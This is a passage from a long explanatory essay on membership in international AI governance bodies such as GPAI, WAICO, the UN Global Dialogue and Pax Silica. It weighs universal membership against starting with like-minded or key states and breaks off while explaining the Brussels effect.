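# Who should be included in international AI governance: all states, like-minded states or a few key states

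## Who is let into international AI bodies, and on what terms

International AI governance is the loose collection of treaties, declarations, summits and standing organisations through which governments try to set common rules for AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of mostly wealthy market democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI in 2019. Governments have since added an expert partnership, a human-rights treaty, a network of institutes that test AI models, a United Nations forum, and two separate groupings, one led by the United States and the other by China. No state belongs to all of them. Governments disagree about who should write the rules and who may join after they are written.

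Britain had that argument in public in the autumn of 2023, when the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had to decide whether to invite China to the first AI Safety Summit. The summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, was about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. LBC's *China invited to Sunak's AI summit despite Westminster spy row* (2023) reported that the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, had confirmed the invitation on 19 September. HuffPost UK's *China invited to UK AI summit despite Commons spy row* quoted him as saying that Britain could not protect its public from AI's risks if it chose to "exclude one of the leading nations in AI tech". News had broken the week before that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing, which the researcher denied, and some Conservative backbenchers wanted the government to classify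 China formally as a threat.

Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to him asking him to reconsider inviting China to the AI summit. Her letter, quoted in The Independent, combined two separate arguments. She wrote that Beijing sees AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security", and so wants different things from it than democracies do. She also wrote that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit. The argument about values would exclude China even if it reliably kept its promises. Her concern about compliance would apply to any state with a poor record, friendly or not, and inspection might address it just as well as exclusion.

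Sunak kept China's invitation to the summit, replying that no strategy for AI could be serious "without at least trying to engage all of the world's leading AI powers". *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), published by the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, contrasted his statement with Truss's. It added that China could contribute detailed AI regulations of its own and examples of deployed systems that already illustrated some of the risks. In GovAI's *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, several experts thought the summit might be a fleeting chance to include China. They reasoned that the OECD and the G7 would probably go on excluding it, and that Beijing would be more inclined to reject principles that Western states had begun drafting without it. One participant disagreed and opposed inviting China.

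Officially, Britain let China into only half of the Bletchley summit. China attended the first day, but Britain left it off the list for the second, when Sunak chaired a smaller meeting of "like-minded" governments. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said the day before that for some sessions "it might not be appropriate for China to join". China's science ministry then announced that its vice-minister, Wu Zhaohui, had been in the second-day meeting too, though The Japan Times (2023) noted that Wu had no part in the official handshakes or the family photograph. The second day produced an agreement on testing AI models. China did not back it, and its ministry would not say why, according to Kontan's *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*.

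### What counts as membership

The weakest form of participation is consultation. Fifteen founding members launched the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) in 2020, and it merged with the OECD's AI work in 2024. It admits companies, trade unions and other international organisations to its plenary meetings as observers, who may speak but have no part in decisions. States can hold similar positions. Estonia became an observer in Pax Silica, the US-led grouping on chip, AI and mineral supply chains, on 25 June 2026 and signed the group's declaration on AI the same day, according to Estonia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*Foreign Minister Tsahkna*, 2026). Taiwan is not a signatory but endorsed Pax Silica's principles in a separate joint statement, according to Startmag's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence*.

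A seat in the negotiation is worth more, and it does not commit a government to the result. Invezz's *US, Britain, and EU sign first international AI treaty for responsible development* (2024) reports that 57 countries negotiated the AI convention of the Council of Europe, the Strasbourg human-rights organisation. The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, lists twenty states and the EU as signatories, the latest being Albania on 15 June 2026. The EU's signature covers the territory of its 27 members, but that still leaves about ten countries that helped to write the treaty and are not covered by any signature.

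A government that signs a treaty of this kind signals support for the text but does not accept its obligations until it ratifies, and those obligations apply once the treaty is in force. The United States and the EU both signed the Council of Europe convention on 5 September 2024. The United States has not ratified it. The EU did so on 15 May 2026, the only ratification listed on the Dutch register.

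On 16 July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the intergovernmental body that China initiated in Shanghai. Others signed later, including Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam at a ceremony on 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). On 9 November, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun counted 38 "founding members" and announced that China had been the first to ratify the agreement (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, Xinhua, 2026). The ministry therefore counts states as founders once they have signed, even if they did so after the opening ceremony. Founding membership is worth having for the chance to shape the first rules, but the title does not guarantee that these states will do so.

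The final issue is voting in the body once it exists. GPAI decides on new members by consensus, according to OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, so every existing member can block an applicant. Brazil and India have this power although neither belongs to the OECD, and either could keep China out if it applied. Under WAICO's agreement, a Council makes decisions and can admit non-member states as observers, while a Secretariat carries the decisions out. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, described WAICO's leadership and governance as still unsettled.

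### Four rules of entry

In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) sort AI bodies' entry conditions into four kinds. Some bodies are open to all, while others admit members based on shared values, capability or region.

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to all UN member states. The African Union, which has a continental AI strategy, admits only African states.

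GPAI admits members on the basis of shared values. An applicant must adhere to the OECD's Recommendation on AI and show that it takes an active part, at home and abroad, in advancing responsible AI "grounded in human rights". It must also be able to nominate experts who know the subject, and pay €20,000 a year. The requirement about experts is a small test of capability, so the categories overlap. The values test is also less strict than the founders' language suggests. They spoke in 2020 of shared democratic values, yet Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, joined in February 2026, according to the OECD. In practice, GPAI seems to judge governments much more on what they will say about AI than on how they came to power.

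Capability is the hardest of the four to illustrate. Guey and colleagues apply the label only to the OECD AI Principles, which they group elsewhere in the same article with texts that tie AI to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A better example may be the network of AI safety institutes founded in 2024. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, it has since become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are institutes that work on evaluating AI models, so a country without one has little to contribute. Guey and colleagues, however, class the network as values-gated.

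Their results also include a fifth label, "club", for the Bletchley and Seoul summits and a statement by BRICS, the grouping named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. In each case, those already inside choose whom to invite. There is no published test for admission, so Sunak could decide China's place at Bletchley by himself and then change it from one day to the next.

### Fifteen bodies on one scale

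Guey and colleagues then asked whether the rule of entry goes with what a body is for. They took fifteen instruments and institutions, read the public founding text of each, and scored how much emphasis it places on each of several families of principle: 0 for none, 0.5 for some, 1 for strong. Five of the families go into a single index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

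A body that stresses only rights and safety scores −2, and one that stresses only the other three scores +3. Each body also gets a separate score for breadth of membership, from 0 (a club) to 1 (universal), and up to five points for formal structure, with one each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

The EU's AI Act scored −2.0, the bottom of the scale. The G7's Hiroshima Process, a code of conduct for AI developers, and the Council of Europe convention both scored −1.5, and GPAI scored −1.0. The UN Dialogue and the UN's scientific panel on AI, coded together, scored 0.0. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics scored +1.0 and WAICO +2.0.

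The four bodies that screen members by their values all score −1.0 or lower, while the four that are open to all score zero or higher. The article's main conclusion from this is that bodies which screen by values concentrate on rights and safety, and open bodies give more room to sovereignty and development. Only two of the fifteen, both Chinese, combine fully open membership with a strong lean towards sovereignty and development. They are WAICO and the Global AI Governance Initiative, a declaration that Beijing issued in 2023.

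The pattern holds in these scores, but it is weaker than it first appears. The four open bodies average about +1.1, but without the two Chinese entries the average falls to +0.5. Regional bodies range from the EU's −2.0 to the African Union's +1.5, so regional membership does not predict a body's orientation. BRICS has closed membership but scores as high as WAICO. The formula also tilts the result slightly, because it adds three principles and subtracts two. A body that gave full weight to all five would score +1.0, the same as UNESCO, and would appear to lean towards development. "Openness" also raises the orientation scores of bodies whose open membership the other axis already measures, which builds in some of the correlation.

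There are other reasons for caution. The authors chose the fifteen cases for prominence and to represent each bloc, from a field where an earlier inventory had found more than a hundred bodies. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the fifth at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, and China and Brazil both later signed the WAICO agreement. The authors declare no competing interests and have published their data, but they did not formally test whether independent coders would give the same scores. They also coded WAICO from its proposed design in June 2026, a month before any country signed, so they compared a founding statement, which is usually generous, with negotiated law. WAICO got one point out of five for machinery, and would get more now that it has a charter and a list of members.

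Guey and colleagues made three testable predictions about WAICO. They expected its members to be mostly developing countries missing from the Western-led bodies, entry to carry no political condition, and few members to also be in GPAI. The evidence from the first 37 signatories, as listed by SESEC, supports all three. Nearly all are in Asia, Africa or Latin America, WAICO says that any state may join, and only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia are also in GPAI. The prediction about overlap is a fairly weak test, though, since Western governments could have stayed away because the organisation is China's, whatever its rule of entry.

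### Where seven governments stand

The table shows the position of the United States, the EU and the five states whose membership matters most to the argument. Each row gives the date of the latest list or event it is based on. "No" means absent from the list on that date.

| Body | United States | EU | Brazil | China | India | Republic of Korea | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 (2026) | Member | Takes part | No | No | No | No | No |
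| OECD (2026) | Member | Takes part | No | No | No | Member | No |
| GPAI, the OECD's AI partnership (2026) | Member | Member | Member | No | Member | Member | No |
| Council of Europe AI convention (June 2026) | Signed, not ratified | Ratified | No | No | No | No | No |
| Network of AI safety institutes, now renamed (2026) | Member | Member | No | No | No | Member | No |
| UN Global Dialogue (July 2026) | Open to it; spoke | Through its member states | Open to it | Open to it; spoke | Open to it | Open to it | Open to it |
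| Pax Silica (June 2026) | Leads it | Signed | No | No | Signed | Member | No |
| WAICO (November 2026) | No | No | Signed | Ratified | No | No | Signed |

India takes part in several international AI initiatives but is not in the testing network. It was a founder of GPAI and hosted the partnership's ministerial council, chaired by Korea and Singapore, in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, according to OECD's *GPAI Council Meeting in New Delhi, India* (2026). It signed the Pax Silica declaration the same day, according to its foreign ministry, cited in Gulf Today's *India joins US-led Pax Silica coalition, signs joint statement on AI partnership* (2026). In November it joined the United States and eight other countries in a further declaration on AI supply chains, as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The UK's AI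 Security Institute (2026) lists the testing network's 2026 members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Korea belongs to that network, the OECD, GPAI and Pax Silica. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) and Startmag both include it in Pax Silica. Korea has not signed the Council of Europe convention. The EU joined Pax Silica later than either Asian country, when the Commission signed on its behalf on 25 June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

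The WAICO row needs more careful reading than the others. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), named Russia among the 29 original signatories but did not mention Brazil. Brazil's entry is based on SESEC's list and on a Reuters report relayed in The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The "No" entries are based on SESEC's list of 37, and Guo did not name the thirty-eighth member in November. That member is unlikely to be the United States, India or Korea, because Beijing would surely have publicized their joining.

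China and Russia are outside every body in the table except the UN Dialogue and WAICO, and WAICO is the only one that the United States and the EU are both outside. Only the UN Dialogue includes all seven, with the EU there through its member states. The United States and China both spoke at it in July 2026 and, according to Reuters, set out rival approaches. Some states take part in both WAICO and a body that China and Russia are outside, and so far joining one has not meant giving up the other. Brazil is in both GPAI and WAICO. Among smaller states, Kazakhstan has joined Pax Silica and WAICO, Kenya belongs to the testing network and WAICO, and Georgia has signed both WAICO's agreement and the Council of Europe convention.

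There are three positions on what should come next. Supporters of universal membership want any sovereign state to be able to join from the start, with no test of values or capability, so that no government has to follow rules it had no part in writing. Others, as Truss did, want like-minded states such as the G7, the EU and similar democracies to agree first, because they expect these states to agree on more. Other states could then join on those terms. A third group, whose position is close to what Sunak and Cleverly argued, would start with the few key states whose absence would defeat the purpose of an agreement, whether or not they share values, and bring in the rest later.

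## The case for including all states from the start

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, is the most prominent supporter of universal membership. Opening the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 July 2026, he told delegates that every country now had a seat. According to the UN's *Setting the Scene*, he warned that a handful of companies and countries held the computing power, data and talent behind the most advanced systems. He said most nations "have had no say in decisions that will shape their futures", and that this concentration would become more entrenched the longer governments waited.

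The Group of 77 (G77), a UN negotiating bloc of more than 130 developing countries, usually speaks jointly with China. In the G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), Uruguay told the Geneva meeting that AI governance "cannot succeed if it is shaped only by those" with the greatest technological capabilities. It called the UN the most legitimate and inclusive forum for AI governance. BRICS leaders took the same position in July 2025, asking for the UN to be at the core of AI governance and for governments to avoid fragmentation and duplication "at all costs". Four of the five states whose membership matters most here, Brazil, China, India and Russia, belong to BRICS and so have endorsed a UN-centred system, at least in writing. Korea, the fifth, will co-chair the next Dialogue.

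These supporters agree more on who should take part than on what the rules should contain. In Geneva, Guterres put safety first among his priorities and asked for common baselines for frontier systems, with common methods of checking them. The G77 described AI as first and foremost a development issue, and wanted finance, technology transfer and "policy space" for each government. The BRICS leaders wanted global governance to operate under national regulatory frameworks, and they confined their guidelines to non-military AI. It would be hard to write one text that sets the common baselines Guterres wants and also leaves governments as free as BRICS would like.

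Sumaya Nur Adan gives the fullest version of the argument in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, written for the research centre GovAI shortly before the Bletchley summit. She offers five reasons for bringing developing countries in early, but her conclusion is more modest than the UN's. She wants a broad set of these countries in a substantial portion of the early talks, and she accepts that rich countries or great powers will sometimes need to meet alone. A case for including all 193 UN members from the first day would have to take her reasons further than she does.

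### Counting the states left out

Nearly everyone who makes this case cites the same two numbers, which come from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). Guterres had set up the body in 2023, with members serving as individuals. It picked seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN and checked which of the 193 member states had taken part in each:

- the OECD AI Principles (2019)
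- the G20 AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe AI convention (2022–2024)
- GPAI's ministerial declaration (2022)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the ministerial declaration of the Seoul summit (2024).

Seven states were in all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 118 were in none. The remaining 68 had joined between one and six, most of them only one or two.

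| UN regional group | Members | In none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Africa | 54 | 48 |

The number of states in every initiative is partly an effect of the sample. Only G7 members could join the G7 statement, so no other state could have joined every initiative. Without that statement the number rises from seven to nine, because two other states had joined all the rest. The number of states in none of the initiatives is more robust, since it stays at 118 when the G7 statement is removed. But it does depend on the decision to leave out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two 2024 General Assembly resolutions, which would have brought in nearly every state. The Advisory Body also did not count states that took part only through the EU or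 the African Union.

Both numbers are also out of date. In January, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) still wrote in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a New York University paper, that 118 countries "remain excluded". A month later, 91 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration of a summit hosted by India, according to TV BRICS's *Representatives of 91 countries and international organisations sign AI Impact Summit Declaration*. But signing a declaration is easy, and the Advisory Body's count does not distinguish states that sign a finished text from those that drafted it. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, made a similar distinction in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). It credited India and the African Union with an active part in shaping that year's Paris summit, yet still put the number of countries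 without a meaningful voice in AI governance at over 100. The change since 2024 has mostly been in attendance, with much less sign that new countries are setting the agenda.

### Five reasons and what they depend on

Adan argues that AI abilities that a few countries have today will probably spread to many more, because AI development is getting cheaper, technical knowledge travels, and key digital resources are free online. A failure in a single country is enough to create some dangers. Adan's example is a country that fails to stop someone from publishing biological design tools that could help make weapons. Such tools need fairly little computing power, and many countries may already have enough.

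This reason holds only if dangerous abilities spread, not just AI in general. Camelli and de Mooij, drawing on ITU figures, note that more than 150 countries have none of the large computing hubs used for AI work, so most states will not be training frontier models soon. However, people in a country with no data centres can still download a published model and do harm with it. Even for this kind of misuse, Adan shows only that these states must join eventually, and she acknowledges that their participation may not matter immediately. A government can accept all of this and still choose to begin with a small group and expand it later.

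Adan's case for including all states now, rather than eventually, depends on a claim about how governments behave. She calls early inclusion a form of diplomatic capital, arguing that countries that take part from the start and feel valued are more likely to stay committed. They can also object before the first agreement fixes some feature that would keep others out, and she blames exclusion for the failure of two earlier economic agreements. Her argument requires that taking part itself makes governments more willing to comply, not just that cooperative governments are more likely to take part.

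Recent UN experience gives some reason to doubt that a role in drafting secures a state's support. In August 2025 the Assembly adopted the resolution creating the Dialogue and a scientific panel by consensus, after eight months of negotiations open to all members. Six months later the United States called the panel an overreach and voted against appointing its members. However, the United States is a superpower with many alternatives, so it may be a poor guide to how Ghana or Peru would behave.

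Adan's point about locking in the wrong features is better supported. Before the Geneva meeting, the UN ran six months of consultations that drew over 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help with skills, institutions and infrastructure, while most other groups put safety first. Guey and colleagues found that bodies that screen members by their values concentrate on rights and safety. A text written in one of these bodies could therefore easily neglect what governments as a whole most want. Adan had already warned in 2023 that developing countries might see frameworks built around the dangers of proliferation as hindering their growth.

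Her third reason is that shutting developing countries out would leave a gap for the West's rivals to fill. She pointed to China's Belt and Road investments and a new BRICS study group on AI, and China has since founded WAICO. But the argument holds only if some states would have stayed away from a rival had the West offered them a seat. Some may want both, or may want something a seat doesn't provide, such as cheap infrastructure. Of her five reasons, this is the only one that appeals to American and British self-interest. It supports courting countries whose loyalties are in doubt, but it doesn't justify including all states.

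Excluded countries also know things that the usual drafters may not. Adan mentions their work gathering and labelling data for AI companies, and their experience of problems that rich countries seldom face. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, give the African Union's 2024 AI strategy as an example. The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by level of risk, from minimal to unacceptable, while the African strategy has four categories of risk: environmental, system-level (such as bias), structural (such as unemployment) and risks to African values, including the loss of indigenous knowledge. The environmental category, which Okolo and Raji connect to Africa's history of pollution from mining and oil, covers electronic waste and the threat that data centres pose to water supplies, which European regulators might well have left out.

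That is a good argument for listening to African experts. It supports giving every African government a seat only if the knowledge cannot get into the rules some other way, such as through an expert panel. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) suggests that it often cannot. It finds that states keep the decisive role in setting the agenda, negotiating and carrying out what they agree, even when many companies and civil society groups take part in AI forums. An expert's point can therefore be dropped from the text if no government backs it, even if she argues it well.

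Adan's last reason is moral. AI systems released in one country affect people everywhere, through misinformation, lost jobs or biased decisions, so those people should have a say in the rules. A UN press release, quoted in IISD's *Secretary-General’s Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*, said the impacts "risk being imposed on most people without their having any say". Unlike the other four reasons, this one holds even if including all states slows agreements and doesn't make states more likely to keep them.

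This argument assumes that governments speak for the people they govern, but many UN members do not hold free elections. The gap between governments and other groups in the UN consultations is another reason to doubt this assumption, though a limited one, since companies and academics do not represent the public either. Some civil society groups from developing countries have complaints that their governments might put more gently. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* reports that both groups blamed "a handful of US and Chinese transnational corporations" for dominating AI. China, which speaks alongside the G77, is unlikely to say that. A right to a say also does not settle whether a state should get a speaking slot, a vote or a veto.

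### The Scientific Panel

The UN has applied the universal model in two bodies that its Advisory Body recommended. The first is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which summarises research for governments and has no power to make rules. The call for nominations, open until 31 October 2025, invited experts from all regions and disciplines, according to IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance*. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* puts the number of candidates at more than 2,600. Guterres recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly voted on the list as a whole. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity.

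The Assembly would normally have approved such a list without a vote, but on 12 February 2026 the United States asked for one. The UN recorded 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not register a vote. The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and said the organisation should stick to peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to an expert nominated by Russia, citing the expert's close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence*.

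The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months after the vote. Its co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, declined to make policy recommendations, saying this would politicise the evidence. The report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights, and warns that methods for controlling AI agents are falling behind what the agents can do. It also attributes the divide between countries both to unequal access and to their differing capacity to influence how AI develops.

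### Two days in Geneva

The Global Dialogue is the political half of the arrangement. Guterres told the opening session that 193 nations were taking part together, but the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that 163 countries sent delegations, still far more than joined any of the seven initiatives the Advisory Body counted. Over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations from outside government also took part, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

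The delegations were not all equally able to take part. Before the meeting, the G77 had asked the organisers to keep avoiding simultaneous sessions, because many of its delegations are too small to cover two rooms at once. Egriselda López, the Salvadoran ambassador who co-chaired the Dialogue, said in her opening speech that taking part effectively requires not only a place in the room but also skills, infrastructure, money and institutions. Universal membership does not provide these other resources, which helps to explain why the G77 kept raising capacity-building.

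The United States took part, but at working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty. Common Dreams reported that her superior, Michael Kratsios, had told the Indian summit in February that "we totally reject global governance of AI". By June the position had softened slightly. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported that a State Department official still opposed global standards but saw some use in coordination on specific harms. The administration objects to standards written in international bodies because adversaries such as Russia and China can shape them. A forum open to every state cannot remove that objection, because it would include both countries.

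The session's two co-chairs wrote a summary, which contains no commitments. It mainly sets out four areas of "emerging convergence", listed in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The first is that AI holds promise for development if countries build capacity as well as gain access. The second is that deep divides persist in computing power, data and skills. The third is that human rights, and children's safety in particular, need protection throughout an AI system's life. The fourth is that no government or company can govern AI alone, and that the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together. Few governments would refuse to sign any of these statements. The four areas do not include the common baselines for frontier systems that Guterres had asked for.

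Governments gave the Dialogue a limited mandate to exchange views and good practice, not to negotiate. It meets for two days a year and gets no new money from the UN's regular budget. The Advisory Body had wanted it to meet twice a year, with governments voluntarily sharing information about serious AI incidents. According to its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), the G77 had pressed for a clear outcome and for continuity. So far the Assembly has authorised only one more session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, although the Panel's term runs until 2029.

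### Whether it is only talk

All this supports the main objection to universal membership, that a forum of 193 states produces only talk. Even Camelli and de Mooij, who want the UN to lead, concede that the OECD and the G7 can move faster on technical standards, and they warned in January against spending the Dialogue's two days on scripted national statements. They propose a "roadmap" with six annexes, including a shared framework for testing frontier models, but governments would have to negotiate those texts, and the Dialogue is not a negotiating body. When officials and experts met in July under the Forum for Cooperation on AI, several described the Geneva meeting as a glass half full, but others found the discussion abstract. Tanner and colleagues record that they doubted the General Assembly would achieve anything substantial in September unless the United States and China first cooperated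 on particular issues.

Defenders reply that the forum's job is to host the right kind of talk. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, argues that governments are making AI policy without agreed measurements or standards, which is like regulating road safety without crash tests. Finlay wants the Panel to supply common evidence, the Dialogue to turn it into direction for policymakers, and the existing network of testing institutes to do the evaluations. Finlay heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society together, and was helping to lead the Geneva session on safety. One speaker at the July forum similarly compared the UN to an orchestra conductor, coordinating existing institutions.

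Some evidence already supports the point about shared science. In Geneva, the G77 cited the Panel's findings as confirmation of what developing countries had long said about concentration. Participants at the July forum credited the same report with widening the UN's discussion from capacity-building to safety and security. The two groups had different priorities but used the same document, which is roughly what Finlay hopes for.

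The reply, however, leaves much of the case for universal membership undefended. Adan's second reason was that states are more likely to keep rules they helped to write, but states do not write rules at the Dialogue. If the Dialogue sets the agenda while the G7, the OECD or a few powerful governments draft the binding texts, most states will only have been consulted. Finlay's best historical example, the International Civil Aviation Organization, has the same problem. Founded in 1944, it made flying safer by replacing a patchwork of national rules with a single framework, but governments have withheld that power from the Dialogue. The stronger claim, that all states can write demanding AI rules together, remains untested.

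### Who gains from the language of inclusion

Governments can also call for inclusion out of self-interest. The BRICS leaders asked for easier access to AI technology and "critical components". For a poor country that may mean affordable computing. For China and Russia, which face American restrictions on advanced chips, it also amounts to a request to lift those restrictions. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference with mostly Chinese contributors, similarly combines a call for a UN-centred system open to all with criticism of export controls and a "zero-sum" outlook, which it blames for leaving less room for cooperation.

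American officials have also invoked sovereignty, in their case to oppose the UN panel. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) offers other countries "sovereign" AI built on American technology. Guterres runs the UN, which would gain most from a UN-centred system.

The five reasons may still hold, and a developing country can want the UN to lead without caring about Chinese chip supplies. But this does mean that a government's conduct is better evidence of what it wants than its speeches. India signed the BRICS statement against duplication in 2025, then joined Pax Silica in February 2026. Brazil, China and Russia also signed the BRICS statement, and all three have since signed up to WAICO, which is outside the UN.

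## The case for starting with the G7, the EU and other like-minded states

In June 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a democratic argument to the G7 leaders for starting with like-minded states. According to *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (Stargardter, 2026), Altman urged them not to leave decisions to AI companies, because "the citizens of the free world make the rules".

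The practical argument is that like-minded states can do things together that a wider group can't. Their laws are already similar, so they have less to negotiate. They can trust each other's reports more, because courts, journalists and opposition parties expose some of the lies. They can include a ban on mass surveillance without having to drop it to get a government that practises it to sign. They also control much of what is needed to build advanced AI, from American chip designs to Dutch chipmaking machines, and they have the capital and rich customers to make it profitable.

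This last advantage matters most, because a group with nothing to offer outsiders would bind only its own members. Supporters disagree about what would draw outsiders in. Some point to control of chips and models, which puts the United States in charge, and others to access to the EU's market.

### Chips and models as the price of entry

The fullest account of the American-led version is *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Amodei expects AI to become the main source of military and economic power, so that a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. He also fears that AI could make repression permanent. He concludes that the most powerful states need to be democracies, or at least to have strong protections against such repression.

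Amodei therefore proposes a coalition whose members share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and work together to deny them to adversaries. They would also make their safety rules compatible, defend one another against hostile AI and spread AI's economic benefits faster among themselves. Each would have to reject AI-powered repression. The coalition would start with "ideologically aligned democracies" and gradually admit less aligned countries willing to meet its standards. Amodei hopes that the whole world would eventually join. If it doesn't, he thinks the coalition would still leave democracies in the best position to "contain and outcompete" the regimes that stay outside.

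A government like India's or Brazil's could join by adopting standards it might find tolerable. China's would have to give up part of the way it rules, so the proposal mostly serves to exclude China.

Amodei was more open to including China in his later essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that AI was improving too fast for safety work to keep up, largely because AI was helping to build its successors. He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He added that the steps did not have to come strictly in that order.

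By November, Amodei was describing the third step as American coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) welcomed the White House's agreement with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Its detailed proposals are for American legislation, including risk assessments, audits and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. So by the end of 2026 his position was that democracies should set the binding rules while the United States talks to China about safety. This goes partway towards starting with key states, although he would still keep the best chips from China.

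In this argument, the export controls also give democracies time to be careful. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, reports Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese projects. If so, denying chips to China gives them more time by widening the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises the November essay as saying that the American advantage is already large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and lists three chip-control bills that Amodei supports. A universal body that let China buy chips freely would reduce that time, and supporters of universal membership seldom say how they would replace it.

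Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks the idea of a "lead" is too vague to support the argument. China could be behind on the best model but ahead in factories or robotics. He also warns that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were about to gain a lasting advantage, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort first. The argument works only if the lead is big enough to allow for caution but not so big that it frightens Beijing into acting, and nobody has shown how to aim for that.

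Anthropic would also gain commercially. Chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, and following one set of rules across many countries would be cheaper. Brookings interpreted the AI executives' appeals to the G7 as an attempt to avoid conflicting national rules, and quoted Amodei asking governments to "resist the temptation to splinter". However, Amodei also wants governments to have the power to block his own company's models.

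A larger difficulty is that the like-minded states' advantages are unevenly distributed. The United States and China together have nine-tenths of the world's computing capacity, according to a Stanford estimate reported by Quartz. All other countries, including the other G7 members, the rest of the EU, India and Korea, share the remaining tenth. America's partners do have some control over the chip supply, mainly through chipmaking machines. But the leverage that Amodei attributes to democracies is mostly American.

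### Rules that travel with products

Europe has little of that kind of power. It does have about 450 million fairly rich consumers, and companies that want to sell to them must follow EU law. In 2012 Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the result the "Brussels effect". Applied to the EU's AI Act, it works like this:

1. The EU sets rules for everyone who sells AI in its market, wherever they are based. The Act also covers some foreign companies whose systems run elsewhere but produce results for use in the EU.
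2. A foreign company, say a Korean maker of software that ranks job applicants, compares the cost of complying with the cost of leaving Europe. For a large company, leaving usually costs more.
3. The company then decides whether to keep a separate, looser version for other markets. If running two versions costs more than following the stricter rules everywhere, it sells the European version worldwide.
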